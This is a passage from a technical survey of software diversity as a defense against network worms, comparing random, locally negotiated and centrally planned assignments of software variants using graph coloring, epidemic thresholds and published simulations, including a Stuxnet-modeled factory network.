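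The formula can also give too low a number if well-connected hosts tend to be neighbors of one another. Consider a network that grows one node at a time, with each new node joining two earlier ones chosen uniformly at random. Older nodes collect more edges and are often linked to other old nodes. The degrees alone give *b* = 4.5, which suggests five variants. The exact threshold that van der Hofstad reports for this model is

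1 / (2(2 + √2)) ≈ 0.146,

and 1/0.146 is about 6.8, so the real number is seven. The practical difference is small in this case, because the large component is extremely small when the open share is only just above the threshold.

Work on diversity has applied the figure of 0.146 to the wrong model. In an appendix, Caballero and colleagues apply it to preferential attachment, where a new node favors earlier nodes in proportion to their degree. They use this model to approximate how internet providers connect to one another. But the theorem they cite, from Bollobás and Riordan's *Slow emergence of the giant component in the growing m-out graph*, is about new nodes that choose uniformly among earlier ones. It also applies to deleting edges, whereas Caballero and colleagues delete nodes.

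The choice of model matters much more than the choice between edges and nodes. For standard preferential attachment, van der Hofstad gives an edge threshold of zero, and the branching argument gives the same answer for nodes. No fixed number of randomly placed variants can therefore break up such a network at every size, whereas a threshold of 0.146 would imply that seven could. The threshold is also sensitive to the exact growth rule. If new nodes choose neighbors in proportion to degree plus one, van der Hofstad's formula gives about 0.046, or 22 variants.

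Caballero and colleagues' conclusion from the figure still holds despite the mistake. They wanted the network to stay connected after one variant failed, which is the opposite of containing a worm. With two variants, half the nodes remain after one variant fails, and that fraction is above the threshold in both models.

### Effect on the epidemic threshold

Random placement can help against a worm while administrators are cleaning it up, even when there are too few variants to break the network apart. O'Donnell and Sethu (2005), in *Software Diversity as a Defense against Viral Propagation*, simulated it on a random graph and on a map of routes between networks using IPv6, the newer version of the internet's addressing system. Random placement raised the epidemic threshold, and an algorithm that used the network's structure raised it further.

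The eigenvalue formula shows roughly how large the first gain can be. In a random graph of 1,000 hosts with mean degree 15, the largest eigenvalue λ₁ is about 16. With four randomly placed variants, each host has fewer than four same-variant neighbors on average, and λ₁ falls to about 5. This raises the threshold 1/λ₁ from about 0.06 to 0.2. Even so, according to the table above, a fast worm that nobody removes would reach nearly a quarter of all hosts.

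The gain is smaller where one hub dominates. If the hub's *d* neighbors have no other edges, λ₁ is √*d*. If *k* variants leave the hub with about *d*/*k* same-variant neighbors, λ₁ falls by a factor of √*k*, so four variants only double the threshold. A coloring algorithm can improve more on random placement here, because two variants are enough for a proper coloring.

### What random placement does not require

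A host that picks its variant at random needs no map of the network, no coordinator and no messages from its neighbors. New hosts can join without causing others to change, and a new edge is no more likely than an old one to have the same variant at both ends. With *k* variants, an average of 1/*k* of the edges have the same variant at both ends, whichever graph connects the hosts. This is useful if attackers rewrite a worm to spread through shared disks instead of e-mail, because an assignment tailored to the e-mail graph may be no better than chance on the shared-disk graph.

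Random placement also doesn't rely on information about neighbors that an attacker could falsify. When hosts choose by comparing variants, a compromised host could lie about which one it runs and lead others to choose poorly. O'Donnell and Sethu analyzed their 2004 algorithms for tolerance to attacks and found that hybrids of several assignment strategies did better than any single one. They concluded that the scheme for introducing diversity must itself be diverse. With random placement, an attacker who can predict or alter a host's random numbers could still influence the result.

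Caballero and colleagues object to random placement mainly because it can produce very unequal shares. In Abilene, a 12-router US research network among their test cases, there is about a 15% chance that nine or more routers end up with the same variant if each draws one of two. A coordinator can prevent this, still without knowing the edges, by shuffling a list with equal numbers of each variant and dealing them out. This also slightly lowers the chance that neighbors match, from 50% to about 45% (5/11) in a network of this size. In a large network the threshold stays the same, because the results also hold when the number of open nodes is fixed in advance, as Janson notes.

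## Letting each host choose by looking at its neighbors

With random placement, a host has the same variant as 1/*k* of its neighbors on average. A host that first checks which variants its neighbors run can usually do better, and it needs to know only its own links. But its neighbors are choosing the same way, and one host's change of variant can undo the benefit of another's.

### Flipping and swapping

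In a doctoral thesis at the University of Warwick, Jackson (2017) describes four procedures that O'Donnell and Sethu tested in 2004. In the simplest, each host draws a variant at random and keeps it. In color flipping, each host checks its neighbors at random intervals and picks a new variant if many of them run its current one. Swapping lets two hosts exchange variants. A hybrid procedure combines flipping and swapping.

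Swapping never changes how many hosts run each variant, so it cannot help a ring of six hosts that all run A. But if they start as A A A B B B, two swaps between neighbors are enough to make every host differ from both of its neighbors. Hosts 3 and 4 exchange variants to give A A B A B B, then hosts 6 and 1 exchange theirs to give B A B A B A.

Flipping works from any starting point but can leave very uneven shares of hosts running each variant. Suppose there are two variants and 999 hosts, each connected only to the same hub. Flipping settles with one variant on the hub and the other on all 999 hosts. This is a proper coloring, but a worm that tries random addresses, as Code Red did, could infect 99.9% of the network.

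O'Donnell and Sethu simulated the procedures on a network built from logs of e-mail between users at Drexel University. In the dissertation, O'Donnell used nine months of e-mail traffic and evaluated the assignments by same-variant edges, the number of separate components and the epidemic threshold. According to Jackson, the hybrid distributed the variants best.

### The local conflict index

Garcia-Lebron and colleagues make the flipping rule precise. They give each host *u* a local conflict index,

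LCI(*u*) = Σ *w*ᵥ δ(*C*(*u*), *C*(*v*)),

where the sum runs over the neighbors *v* of *u*, and *C*(*u*) is the variant that *u* runs. The term δ is 1 if the two variants are the same and 0 otherwise. The weight *w*ᵥ is the degree of *v* raised to the power β, a tuning parameter unrelated to the infection probability β used earlier. With β = 0, every weight is 1 and the index counts same-variant neighbors. With β = 1, it adds up their degrees, so sharing a variant with a hub costs more than sharing one with a poorly connected host.

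Each host starts with a random variant. At each step, the procedure selects one host at random. If any of its neighbors has the same variant, the host takes the variant that gives it the lowest index, choosing at random among ties. Otherwise, it keeps its current variant.

For example, suppose a hub *h* is connected to hosts *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and that *a* is also connected to *b*, and *c* to *d*. The graph is two triangles that share the hub. The hub has degree 4, and each other host has degree 2. With only two variants, at least two hosts in each triangle must run the same variant, so every assignment has at least two same-variant edges. The table starts with every host running variant A.

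| Move | *h a b c d* | Same-variant edges | Largest same-variant component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A A A A A | 6 | 5 |
| *a* switches to B | A B A A A | 4 | 4 |
| *c* switches to B | A B A B A | 2 | 3 |
| *b* switches to B (β = 1 only) | A B B B A | 2 | 2 |
| *d* switches to B (β = 1 only) | A B B B B | 2 | 2 |

The first two moves lower the index under either setting. After those moves, host *b* has one neighbor running A, the hub, and one running B, host *a*. With β = 0 the two variants tie, so *b* stays on A. With β = 1, *b* scores 4 on A and 2 on B, so it switches to B for the lower score, and *d* does the same. The number of same-variant edges stays at two, but neither now touches the hub.

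The difference grows with the number of triangles that share the hub. With 100 triangles, the β = 0 rule can stop with the hub matching one host in each, so a worm can reach 101 hosts through 100 same-variant edges. With β = 1, the other 200 hosts form 100 matching pairs. This also leaves 100 same-variant edges, but a worm with one exploit can infect at most two hosts. The largest eigenvalue λ₁ falls from 10 to 1, which raises the epidemic threshold from 0.1 to 1. Random tie-breaking would only partly solve the problem for β = 0, because the hub would still match a neighbor in about two thirds of the triangles on average.

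### Why the moves stop

Suppose β = 0 and hosts switch variants one at a time, each only when the switch reduces its own number of same-variant neighbors. If a host goes from five such neighbors to two, the network loses three same-variant edges, because a switch affects only the edges of the host that makes it. Every switch therefore lowers the total number of same-variant edges by at least one, and the total cannot fall below zero, so the switching must stop. On the Spanish university's e-mail network, with 5,451 edges, a random start with ten variants leaves about 545 same-variant edges, so the hosts can make at most about 545 switches.

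Once no host can reduce its number of same-variant neighbors by switching, at most 1/*k* of each host's neighbors share its variant, where *k* is the number of variants. For a host with *d* neighbors, the numbers running each variant add up to *d*, so the least common variant runs on at most *d*/*k* of them. If more than *d*/*k* neighbors shared the host's variant, the host could still improve by switching to the least common one. Random placement achieves 1/*k* only on average, and an individual host can have a much larger share of neighbors running its variant.

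Since λ₁ is never greater than the largest degree, the guarantee also puts the epidemic threshold at no less than *k* divided by the largest degree in the original network. However, the guarantee doesn't always limit component size. On a large square grid with two variants, hosts might settle into alternating rows of A and B. Each host inside the grid then has two neighbors with its own variant and two with the other, so it gains nothing by switching, and a worm can spread along an entire row. A checkerboard would confine the worm to the first host. With three variants, each host on the grid ends with at most one same-variant neighbor, so no component is larger than two. The same limit holds on any network once *k* is more than half the largest degree.

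A similar argument works for other values of β. Each same-variant edge gets a score equal to the product of the weights of its two ends. When a host lowers its own index, the sum of these scores falls by the drop in the index times the host's weight. In the example with two triangles and β = 1, the sum goes from 40 to 28, 16, 12 and finally 8. When the moves stop, a host's same-variant neighbors account for at most 1/*k* of the total weight of its neighbors, though they may make up more than 1/*k* of its neighbors by count.

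Garcia-Lebron and colleagues' own rule also allows sideways moves, in which a host switches between tied variants. These moves can free an assignment that no single switch improves, such as A A B B A B on the six-host ring. If host 2 switches sideways to B, the ring becomes A B B B A B, and host 3 can then complete a proper coloring by switching to A. On a ring of five hosts, however, two variants always leave at least one same-variant edge, and sideways moves can move it around the ring forever.

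Garcia-Lebron and colleagues leave open whether their process converges and to what. The argument above shows that with β = 0 the count of same-variant edges never rises and eventually stays constant, even if the assignment keeps changing. It does not show how close the final count is to the lowest possible. In Garcia-Lebron and colleagues' simulations, the number of updates per host before the count settled grew roughly with the logarithm of the network's size when there were about enough variants for a proper coloring, and in proportion to the size when there were too few.

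### When neighbors move together

The proof fails if neighbors switch variants at the same time. Suppose two neighboring hosts both run A, and B is the only alternative. Each detects the conflict and switches to B, so they still match. At the next step both switch back, and they can repeat this forever. Outdated information has the same effect, since a host may respond to a variant that its neighbor has already dropped.

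Randomness breaks the cycle. If each of the two hosts moves with probability 1/2, exactly one of them moves in half of all rounds, so the conflict lasts two rounds on average. The random intervals in O'Donnell and Sethu's flipping procedure serve the same purpose. Hosts that are not neighbors can safely move at the same time because their improvements add up.

Hosts can also exchange messages about their tentative choices of variant and install software only once those choices stop changing. Sideways moves and repeated attempts then require extra messages but no extra installations.

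### Enough variants for a proper coloring

If *k* is larger than the largest degree Δ, then *d*/*k* is below 1 for every host, and one-at-a-time improvement always ends in a proper coloring. Computer scientists have studied how many rounds hosts need to find such a coloring when they all work at once. In each round, every host can send a message to each of its neighbors.

A simple random method works well with Δ + 1 variants. In each round, every undecided host tosses a coin. On heads, it proposes a random variant that none of its decided neighbors has taken, and keeps it unless a neighbor proposes the same one. A host with *r* undecided neighbors has at least *r* + 1 variants to choose from. Each of those neighbors makes a proposal with probability 1/2, and that proposal matches the host's with probability at most 1/(*r* + 1). A host that proposes therefore has less than a 1/2 chance of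 a clash, so each undecided host settles with probability greater than 1/4 in each round. Out of 1,000 hosts, the expected number still undecided after 25 rounds is less than one.

Newer algorithms need far fewer rounds on very large networks. Chang, Li and Pettie (2017), in *An Optimal Distributed (∆ + 1)-Coloring Algorithm*, give a randomized method that takes on the order of log\* Δ rounds, plus the time a deterministic method needs to finish small leftover pieces. The function log\* is the number of times one must take the logarithm of a number to reach 1 or less. With base-2 logarithms, it is five for 10⁸⁰. Flin, Halldórsson and Nolin (2024), in *Decentralized Distributed Graph Coloring*, reach on the order of log\* *n* rounds on networks whose degrees are large enough, even when each node to be colored is a cluster of machines. A defender could use this algorithm if every machine in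 an office had to run the same variant.

Faster algorithms do little for a defender who has only a few variants. The best-connected user in the Spanish e-mail network has 71 neighbors, so the guarantee requires 72 variants. *Deterministic Distributed Vertex Coloring* (2020) gives an algorithm that finds a coloring with Δ colors, when one exists and Δ is at least 3, in O(log² Δ · log² *n*) rounds, but this would save only one variant out of 72. In *Distributed Graph Coloring Made Easy*, Maus shows that allowing *t* times as many colors divides the main part of the running time by *t*, but a defender would usually prefer to wait longer and use fewer variants.

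*Deterministic Distributed Vertex Coloring* has another result that is more useful for networks with hubs. The number of colors required is only slightly more than twice the graph's arboricity, however large the biggest hub is. Arboricity is the smallest number of forests (graphs without cycles) that together contain all the graph's edges. If each new node joins two earlier ones, one forest can hold every node's first link and another its second, so the arboricity is at most two and about four colors are enough. If the nodes choose in order of arrival, three are enough, because each has at most two earlier neighbors to avoid. This holds even under preferential attachment, where no fixed number of colors is enough for random placement.

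### What the 2018 experiments found

Garcia-Lebron and colleagues compared their procedure with random placement on the 1,000-node random and heavy-tailed networks described earlier. They ran the procedure with β = 0 and with the best β they found between −2 and 2, averaging each result over 150 runs. As they added variants, the share of same-variant edges and the largest component both shrank much faster than under random placement. With ten variants, the procedure came very close to a proper coloring on both networks.

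Random placement of ten variants would leave about 750 of the random network's roughly 7,500 edges with the same variant at both ends. Random placement needs around 15 variants to eliminate large components, so looking at neighbors achieves more with ten variants than random placement does with 15.

On the random network, the best value of β was close to zero, and tuning it made no significant difference. On the heavy-tailed network, the best value was near zero with three variants but clearly positive with nine. Giving hubs extra weight reduced the number of same-variant edges, which is surprising because the β = 0 rule minimizes that number at every step.

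Garcia-Lebron and colleagues leave the reason to future work, but the number of neighbors each host has may explain it. A host with fewer neighbors than there are variants can always find a variant that none of its neighbors runs. A positive β moves conflicts from hubs toward such hosts, which can then remove them. Based on the networks' degree distributions, about 61% of hosts on the heavy-tailed network have eight or fewer neighbors, compared with about 4% on the random network. The heavy-tailed network therefore has many hosts that can always avoid conflicts when there are nine variants, but none when there are three, because every host has at least five neighbors.

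On the e-mail network of 1,133 users, the procedure again did much better than random placement, and a handful of variants broke the network into small components. The best value of β is less clear there. Garcia-Lebron and colleagues report that with more than four variants, values near zero tended to keep the largest component smallest, but also that β = 1 did better than β = 0 for a wide range of variant counts. Defenders could simulate both settings on their own network before choosing one.

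They also divided 1,000 nodes into two equal communities and varied the probability of an edge within a community (*p*ᵢₙ) and between communities (*p*ₒᵤₜ). They kept the sum of the two at 0.02 so that the average degree stayed at about 10. As *p*ᵢₙ rose, the share of same-variant edges and the largest component grew, so they concluded that community structure makes a network harder to diversify.

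Some of the measured advantage of a low *p*ᵢₙ comes from how well a network of two communities suits a small number of variants. If *p*ᵢₙ is zero, every edge runs between the communities, so giving each community its own variant produces a proper coloring with just two variants. If *p*ᵢₙ is 0.002, only about a tenth of the edges join hosts running the same variant under that assignment. Once all the edges are inside the communities, every edge does, and each community needs its own mixture of variants.

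Tightly knit groups, which this model mostly lacks, cause a further problem in real networks. An office where 20 people all e-mail one another is a complete graph, so the local rule does no better there than assigning the variants at random in equal numbers. With four variants, at least five people must share a variant, and they form a single connected component. Dense sensor networks, where each device has many more neighbors than there are variants, have the same problem.

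### When links change

Jackson objects that coloring algorithms tend to need knowledge of every link and may be impractical in a network of moving devices. The local rule avoids only the first problem. Suppose a network has a proper coloring and a new link joins two hosts that run the same variant. That link is then the only same-variant edge, so at most one improving move can follow. But if links change every few minutes, even one installation per change may be too many.

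The 2020 survey *Diversity-By-Design for Dependable and Secure Cyber-Physical Systems* finds that most research on diversity assumes components stay fixed once in place, and that few researchers have examined drawbacks such as configuration overhead. The evidence for the local procedures is therefore strongest on networks with fairly stable links. On a network that changes constantly, random placement takes less work and never becomes outdated.

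### False reports

Jackson describes an attack that O'Donnell and Sethu simulated, in which one variant was vulnerable and the attacker tried to move every host onto it. Malicious hosts gave false information about their own variants or about the swaps they proposed.

One false report from a neighbor can make a host choose the wrong variant. Suppose a host has five neighbors, of which three run A and two run B. It should choose B, because fewer neighbors run it. If one of the A neighbors reports B instead, the host counts two running A and three running B, so it chooses A and matches three neighbors. An attacker with an exploit for A can then compromise this host too, and can reach it through any of those three neighbors.

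With β = 0, a host still chooses a variant that at most *d*/*k* of its neighbors report. If *f* neighbors report falsely, the host actually matches at most *d*/*k* + *f* of its neighbors. A host with 12 neighbors and four variants to choose from would normally settle with at most three matches, but two dishonest neighbors could raise that maximum to five. Malicious hosts could also keep changing their reports to prevent their neighbors from settling.

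Weighting by degree removes that limit, because a malicious host can also lie about its degree. Suppose β = 1, two variants are available, and 11 of a host's 12 neighbors run A and have degree 4. The twelfth neighbor is malicious and reports that it runs B and has degree 1,000. The neighbors running A have a total weight of 44, while the one reporting B has a weight of 1,000, so the host chooses A and matches all 11 honest neighbors. A positive β gives hubs extra protection, but it is worth using only if hosts can check, or at least cap, the degrees their neighbors report.

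Swapping can also be abused in a different way. A malicious host could trade a vulnerable variant for a safe one, then claim to have the vulnerable variant again and offer the same trade to another host. An honest swap doesn't change how many hosts run each variant, but each of these swaps spreads the vulnerable variant to another host.

The hybrid made O'Donnell and Sethu's attack harder because the attacker could not tell whether a target would flip or swap next. A false report designed to influence a flip has no effect if the host swaps instead. Each attempt is therefore less likely to succeed, but an attacker can repeat the report until the host flips.

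O'Donnell's dissertation examines the trade-off between how well an algorithm assigns variants and how well it tolerates attack. A host that always responds to its neighbors' reports can avoid more conflicts than one that chooses at random, but it gives an attacker more influence.

### Coloring as a game

The local rule is also a game in which each host is a player and its payoff is the number of neighbors that run a different variant. Hosts stop switching at a Nash equilibrium, where no host can raise its payoff by changing only its own variant. An equilibrium can be far from the best assignment for the whole network, as the grid with alternating rows shows.

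Touhiduzzaman, Hahn and Srivastava (2018), in *A Diversity-based Substation Cyber Defense Strategy utilizing Coloring Games*, apply the idea to the power grid. Their players are the firewalls, virtual private networks and other security mechanisms that protect electrical substations. Each chooses a software package, whose number *c* from 1 to 10 represents its security strength. A mechanism's vulnerability Ψ is the likelihood that an attacker will use that type of mechanism, multiplied by the effect on the grid of losing the substation. The payoff for mechanism *v* is

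*U*(*v*) = Σ |*c*(*v*)Ψ(*v*) − *c*(*w*)Ψ(*w*)|,

where the sum runs over its neighbors *w*. In each round, a player that matches a neighbor is unsatisfied and must choose again. The game ends when every player is satisfied, which means the coloring is proper. Touhiduzzaman and colleagues allow at most Δ + 2 packages, one more than a proper coloring can ever require.

They treat every Nash equilibrium as a proper coloring, but the payoff formula alone does not ensure this, because it gives higher payoffs for larger differences in strength, not just for different packages. Suppose four mechanisms are all neighbors of one another, have equal vulnerability (Ψ = 1), and can choose any package from 1 to 10. If two choose 1 and two choose 10, each has a payoff of 18, and any mechanism that changed its choice alone would lower its own payoff. This is a Nash equilibrium in which two pairs of neighbors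 share a package, although there are more than enough packages for all four to differ. The separate rule that unsatisfied mechanisms must choose again leads to a proper coloring.

Touhiduzzaman and colleagues count an attacker's paths to each of two substations in a small example, before and after diversification. If the attacker has one exploit, the number of paths to the first substation stays at three and the number to the second falls from two to one. With two exploits, the number falls from five to four for the first substation and from six to five for the second. The gains are small, partly because an attacker can still enter a substation directly through a mechanism that the exploit defeats, whatever its neighbors run.

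Mechanisms in the game also choose in a set order. Those at the most critical substations go first and get the strongest software, and within each group those with the most neighbors go first. This protects the places where a break-in would do the most harm, but someone must rank every mechanism in advance, and assessing how critical a substation is requires a model of the entire grid.

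## Planning the whole assignment centrally

A planner with a map of the whole network can compare complete assignments before anyone installs software. This avoids dead ends such as the grid that settles into alternating rows of A and B. The planner still has to choose what to minimize, and finding the best assignment may take far too long.

### Minimizing same-variant edges

Give the edge between hosts *u* and *v* a weight *w*ᵤᵥ. The weight can be 1 for every edge, or higher where a worm would cross more easily. The total weight of same-variant edges is

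Σ *w*ᵤᵥ δ(*C*(*u*), *C*(*v*)),

where the sum runs over all edges and, as in the local conflict index, δ is 1 only if the two variants match. The planner wants the assignment of *k* variants that makes this total as small as possible. Because the combined weight of all edges is fixed, the same assignment maximizes the weight of edges whose ends differ. Mathematicians call this problem max-*k*-cut, because it divides the nodes into *k* groups and cuts as much weight as possible between them.

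With *k* variants, random placement cuts 1 − 1/*k* of the total edge weight on average. A planner can guarantee at least that much by assigning variants one host at a time, giving each host the variant that its already assigned neighbors use least, measured by edge weight. By the same counting argument as for local recoloring, edges between hosts with the same variant then carry at most 1/*k* of the total weight.

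Finding the best assignment is NP-hard, which means that an algorithm that solved every case quickly would also solve a large family of problems for which no fast algorithm is known. With three or more variants, it is hard because the minimum number of same-variant edges is zero exactly when the graph has a proper coloring, and deciding whether one exists is NP-hard. With two variants, a proper coloring is easy to find if there is one, but minimizing same-variant edges is still NP-hard when there isn't.

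A guarantee that an assignment will cut close to the maximum number of edges can still leave many edges open to a worm. Suppose ten variants are enough to properly color a network with 5,000 edges. Random placement cuts about 4,500 edges, or 90% of the maximum, but leaves about 500 open to a worm, while the best assignment leaves none. With three or more variants, no fast algorithm can guarantee staying within a fixed multiple of the smallest possible number of same-variant edges unless P = NP, because it would have to find a proper coloring whenever one exists.

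Planning also gains little where everyone is connected to everyone else. In the office of 20 people who all e-mail one another, the best assignment of four variants still gives 21% of edges the same variant at both ends, compared with an average of 25% for random assignment. Planning helps much more in a network without cycles, where two variants are enough to avoid any same-variant edges, while assigning the two at random leaves an average of half the edges with the same variant at both ends.

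### Minimizing the largest component

The assignment with the fewest same-variant edges can be bad at containing a worm. Suppose a hub connects to every host in 100 groups of three, and the hosts within each group also connect to one another, for a total of 600 edges. With two variants, giving one host in each group the hub's variant minimizes the number of same-variant edges.

| Assignment | Same-variant edges | Largest same-variant component | Epidemic threshold |
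|---|---|---|---|
| One host in each group matches the hub | 200 | 101 | 0.1 |
| No host matches the hub | 300 | 3 | 0.5 |

The second assignment has as many same-variant edges as random placement does on average, but a worm with one exploit can infect at most three hosts. The threshold is also higher, because the largest eigenvalue falls from 10 (for a hub with 100 matching neighbors) to 2 (for a triangle).

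Several algorithms are therefore designed to produce small components directly. *Toward Software Diversity in Heterogeneous Networked Systems* (Huang, Zhu and Erbacher, 2014) presents an algorithm that chooses off-the-shelf software for each host to confine a worm to an isolated "island", and allows for hosts with different requirements. *A software assignment algorithm for minimizing worm damage in networked systems* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues) presents an algorithm with the same aim.

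Huang, Zhu and Guan, in *Multi-objective Software Assignment for Active Cyber Defense*, also consider how serious a flaw would be. For each program, they multiply the size of the largest connected group of hosts running it by the severity of its vulnerability, then minimize the highest of these products. A program with severity 2 on a group of 50 hosts counts as much as one with severity 5 on a group of 20.

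Their planner also aims to break as few configuration preferences as possible and to give users software they rate highly. These aims conflict, so the method looks for assignments that cannot improve on one aim without getting worse on another. It uses ant colony optimization, a search technique modeled on the scent trails of ants. Each simulated ant builds a complete assignment host by host, choosing programs at random but favoring those that score well at that host and those that appeared in good earlier assignments. After each round, the algorithm strengthens the trail for the best assignments and lets older trails fade.

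Huang and colleagues tested the method on networks of 200 hosts with an average of four neighbors each. There were ten kinds of software, with four alternatives for each. The table lists three of the assignments the search found.

| Assignment | Severity | Penalty for broken preferences | Total user rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest severity | 56.1 | 5,866 | 2,782 |
| Lowest penalty | 129.3 | 2,578 | 1,809 |
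| Highest rating | 70.5 | 5,063 | 2,973 |

Meeting the configuration preferences as far as possible more than doubles the severity, while the assignment with the highest user rating has a severity only about a quarter above the lowest. Huang and colleagues did not compare their method with other assignment algorithms, because none of those handled several aims at once, so the test does not show how close these results are to the best possible. They report that the running time grew exponentially with network size but remained practical for medium-sized networks.

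### When small components are possible

Haxell, Szabó and Tardos proved in 2003 that if no node has more than four neighbors, two colors are enough to keep every single-color component to six nodes or fewer. With up to five neighbors, two colors can still keep components below a fixed size however large the graph is, but the limit they proved is 20,000 nodes.

When hosts can have six neighbors, two variants are not always enough to keep same-variant components below a fixed size. The board of the game Hex is an example. It is a diamond of hexagonal cells in which each inner cell touches six others, and however two players fill it, one of them has a connected path between their own two opposite sides. If the cells are hosts and the players are variants, a board of 100 by 100 always has a same-variant component of at least 100 hosts, and this minimum grows with the board. With a third variant,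 no two neighboring hosts on the board need to share a variant, because the cells have a proper coloring with three colors.

With seven neighbors per node, the outcome can be much worse. Linial, Matoušek, Sheffet and Tardos (2008), in *Graph colouring with no large monochromatic components*, show that for some of these graphs, every assignment of two colors leaves a connected single-color component containing a fixed share of the nodes. On a large network of this kind, even a perfect planner with two variants cannot keep a worm to a small part of the network.

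Networks with larger degrees need more variants, but the two-color results still apply within groups of hosts. The planner first divides the hosts into groups, using the local recoloring rule to limit how many neighbors each host has in its own group. It then gives each group two variants that no other group uses. In the Spanish university's e-mail network, the best-connected user has 71 neighbors. With 15 groups, every user has at most four neighbors in the same group, so 30 variants guarantee components of six or fewer, while guaranteeing a proper coloring would take 72.

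Thirty variants are still far more than most defenders have. These guarantees must cover the worst possible graph, but a handful of variants broke up the actual e-mail network in Garcia-Lebron and colleagues' simulations. A planner would therefore learn more from running an algorithm on the real network than from the general guarantees.

### Coloring the map instead of the sensors

Dense sensor networks are difficult for any method that colors individual devices. A sensor may have dozens of others within radio range, many of them in range of one another, so four variants cannot come close to a proper coloring. Yang, Zhu and Cao (2008), in *Improving sensor network immunity under worm attacks*, showed on real sensors that a worm could spread through a buffer overflow in the sensors' program, then looked for a way to contain it with only a few variants of that program.

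Yang and colleagues instead divide the area into cells and give every sensor in a cell the same variant. A worm can therefore take over a whole cell, but the variants repeat in a four-color pattern that keeps cells with the same variant apart. On a map of square cells, for example, rows of A B A B could alternate with rows of C D C D. Any two A cells then have another cell between them. If a cell is wider than the radio range, a worm with an exploit for A cannot spread from one A cell to another. A checkerboard of two variants would not work, because matching cells would touch at their corners.

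The method allows many same-variant edges in order to keep components small. Suppose sensors average 40 neighbors each. If the cells are squares as wide as the radio range, each contains about 13 sensors, because its area is 1/π of the area the radio covers. Assigning four variants at random would give each sensor about ten matching neighbors, perhaps fewer than it has in its cell, but matching sensors would be linked across the whole area.

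Percolation explains this difference. When points lie at random on a plane and each connects to every other within a fixed distance, a component that spans the area appears once the average number of neighbors exceeds about 4.5. Ten matching neighbors are well above that threshold, so nearly all the sensors with one variant form a single component. In a network of 10,000 sensors with four equally common variants, that component would contain almost 2,500 sensors, compared with about 13 in a cell. Color flipping lowers the number of matches somewhat, but not enough to break up the component.

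Sensors sometimes land in the wrong cells, and a worm can use a stray A sensor in a B cell to move toward the next A cell. If 15% of the sensors are misplaced and spread evenly over the other three variants' cells, about one in 20 sensors in a B cell is a stray A sensor. Each stray then has about two other stray A sensors within range, fewer than the 4.5 needed for a connected component that spans a wide area.

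Even below the threshold, two or three stray sensors in the right places may bridge a narrow gap. Wider cells make this less likely but put more sensors at risk in each cell. Yang and colleagues account for such placement errors by using percolation theory to choose their scheme's settings.

Yang and colleagues state that their algorithm takes polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size. Their count ignores backtracking, in which the algorithm reaches a dead end and undoes earlier choices. In the worst case, backtracking can make the number of steps grow exponentially. This matters for maps with irregular cells, but a regular grid needs no search because the planner can repeat the pattern.

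### Products that share some flaws

Max-*k*-cut treats two variants as either the same or completely different. Li and colleagues instead use the similarity of each pair of products and compare neighboring hosts service by service. If α(*h*, *s*) is the product that provides service *s*, such as the browser, on host *h*, the planner minimizes

Σ φ(*h*, *s*) + Σ sim(α(*h*, *s*), α(*h*′, *s*)).

The first sum covers every service on every host, and φ is the cost of choosing a particular product there. The second sum covers every pair of neighboring hosts *h* and *h*′ and every service that both run. The problem becomes max-*k*-cut again when each host has one service, φ is constant, and each product has similarity 1 with itself and 0 with all others.

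The cost φ encodes practical constraints. It is normally the same small constant for every product, but a planner can give a forbidden combination, such as Internet Explorer on Linux, an infinite cost so that the solver avoids it. Each host also has its own list of possible products, and a machine that must keep its old software has only one product listed for each service.

To find a good assignment, Li and colleagues use the sequential tree-reweighted message passing (TRW-S) algorithm. It relies on the problem being easy to solve on a tree, a connected graph without cycles. Working inward from the ends of a tree's branches, one can compute the lowest cost of each branch for every product that the host it attaches to might run. TRW-S covers the network with overlapping trees, divides the costs among them and solves each one. The sum of the trees' minimum costs is a lower bound on the cost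 of any assignment. The algorithm repeatedly adjusts how it divides the costs to try to raise this bound and get overlapping trees to assign the same product to each host they share.

If the trees agree on every host's product, the assignment is the best possible. Li and colleagues write that the algorithm finds an optimal solution in most cases, but diversification can easily produce exceptions. Suppose, for example, that three hosts are all connected to each other and there are two products with nothing in common. Every tree in this triangle has a proper coloring, so the lower bound is zero, but any real assignment must give one pair of neighbors the same product. The algorithm may well find such an assignment, but a lower bound of zero is not enough to prove that it is optimal. The assignments that Li and colleagues call "optimal" are therefore better described as the best the solver found.

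Pairs of neighbors that add the same amount to the total can also differ in how easily a worm spreads between them. Suppose one pair has similarity 0.5 for operating systems and 0.5 for browsers, while another has 1 and 0. Both pairs add 1 to the total. A worm that uses its most promising exploit has a 50% chance of crossing between the first pair but is certain to cross between the second. Minimizing the highest similarity on each edge would protect better against this worm.

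### A factory network modeled on Stuxnet

Li and colleagues tested the method on a model of a 29-host industrial control network. They based the attack on Stuxnet, a worm that used four previously unknown flaws to reach computers controlling industrial equipment. In the model, office machines, remote users and outside vendors connect through firewalls to an older control network. The planner can choose products for most of the newer machines, but the legacy machines must keep the products they already have.

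The attacker starts on an office computer with three exploits, one each for operating systems, browsers and databases, and tries to reach a server that controls field devices. The chances of reaching it, converted from the logarithms that Li and colleagues report, are as follows.

| Assignment | Chance of reaching the target |
|---|---|
| Same products wherever possible | 1.05% |
| Random | 0.27% |
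| Optimized, with four hosts fixed by company policy | 0.15% |
| Optimized, without added constraints | 0.09% |

Random placement cuts the risk to a quarter of its level under uniform products, and optimized placement cuts it to about a third of the random level. The comparison uses a single random assignment, so another draw might have done better or worse. The small absolute figures also depend on an assumed 8% chance of success whenever the attacker switches to a different kind of service, so the ratios between assignments are more informative than the percentages.

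Li and colleagues also measured how many simulation steps the worm took to reach its target from five entry points, averaging 1,000 runs for each. In these simulations, they compared the optimized assignments only with uniform products, not with random placement.

| Entry point | Optimized | Four hosts fixed | Product combinations also banned | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office computer c1 | 45.3 | 28.0 | 14.5 | 14.3 |
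| Office computer c4 | 37.6 | 16.8 | 15.8 | 12.7 |
| Client workstation e3 | 52.7 | 44.4 | 45.1 | 19.3 |
| Remote workstation r4 | 52.5 | 48.5 | 46.3 | 18.9 |
| Vendor computer v1 | 24.1 | 15.2 | 14.7 | 15.9 |

Without added constraints, the optimized assignment delays the worm from every entry point and roughly triples the time from four of them. A few constraints can remove most of that gain. Fixing four hosts and banning Internet Explorer on Linux cuts the time from c1 to almost exactly that of the uniform assignment. From v1, both constrained assignments do slightly worse than the uniform assignment, although Li and colleagues describe the uniform one as the weakest.

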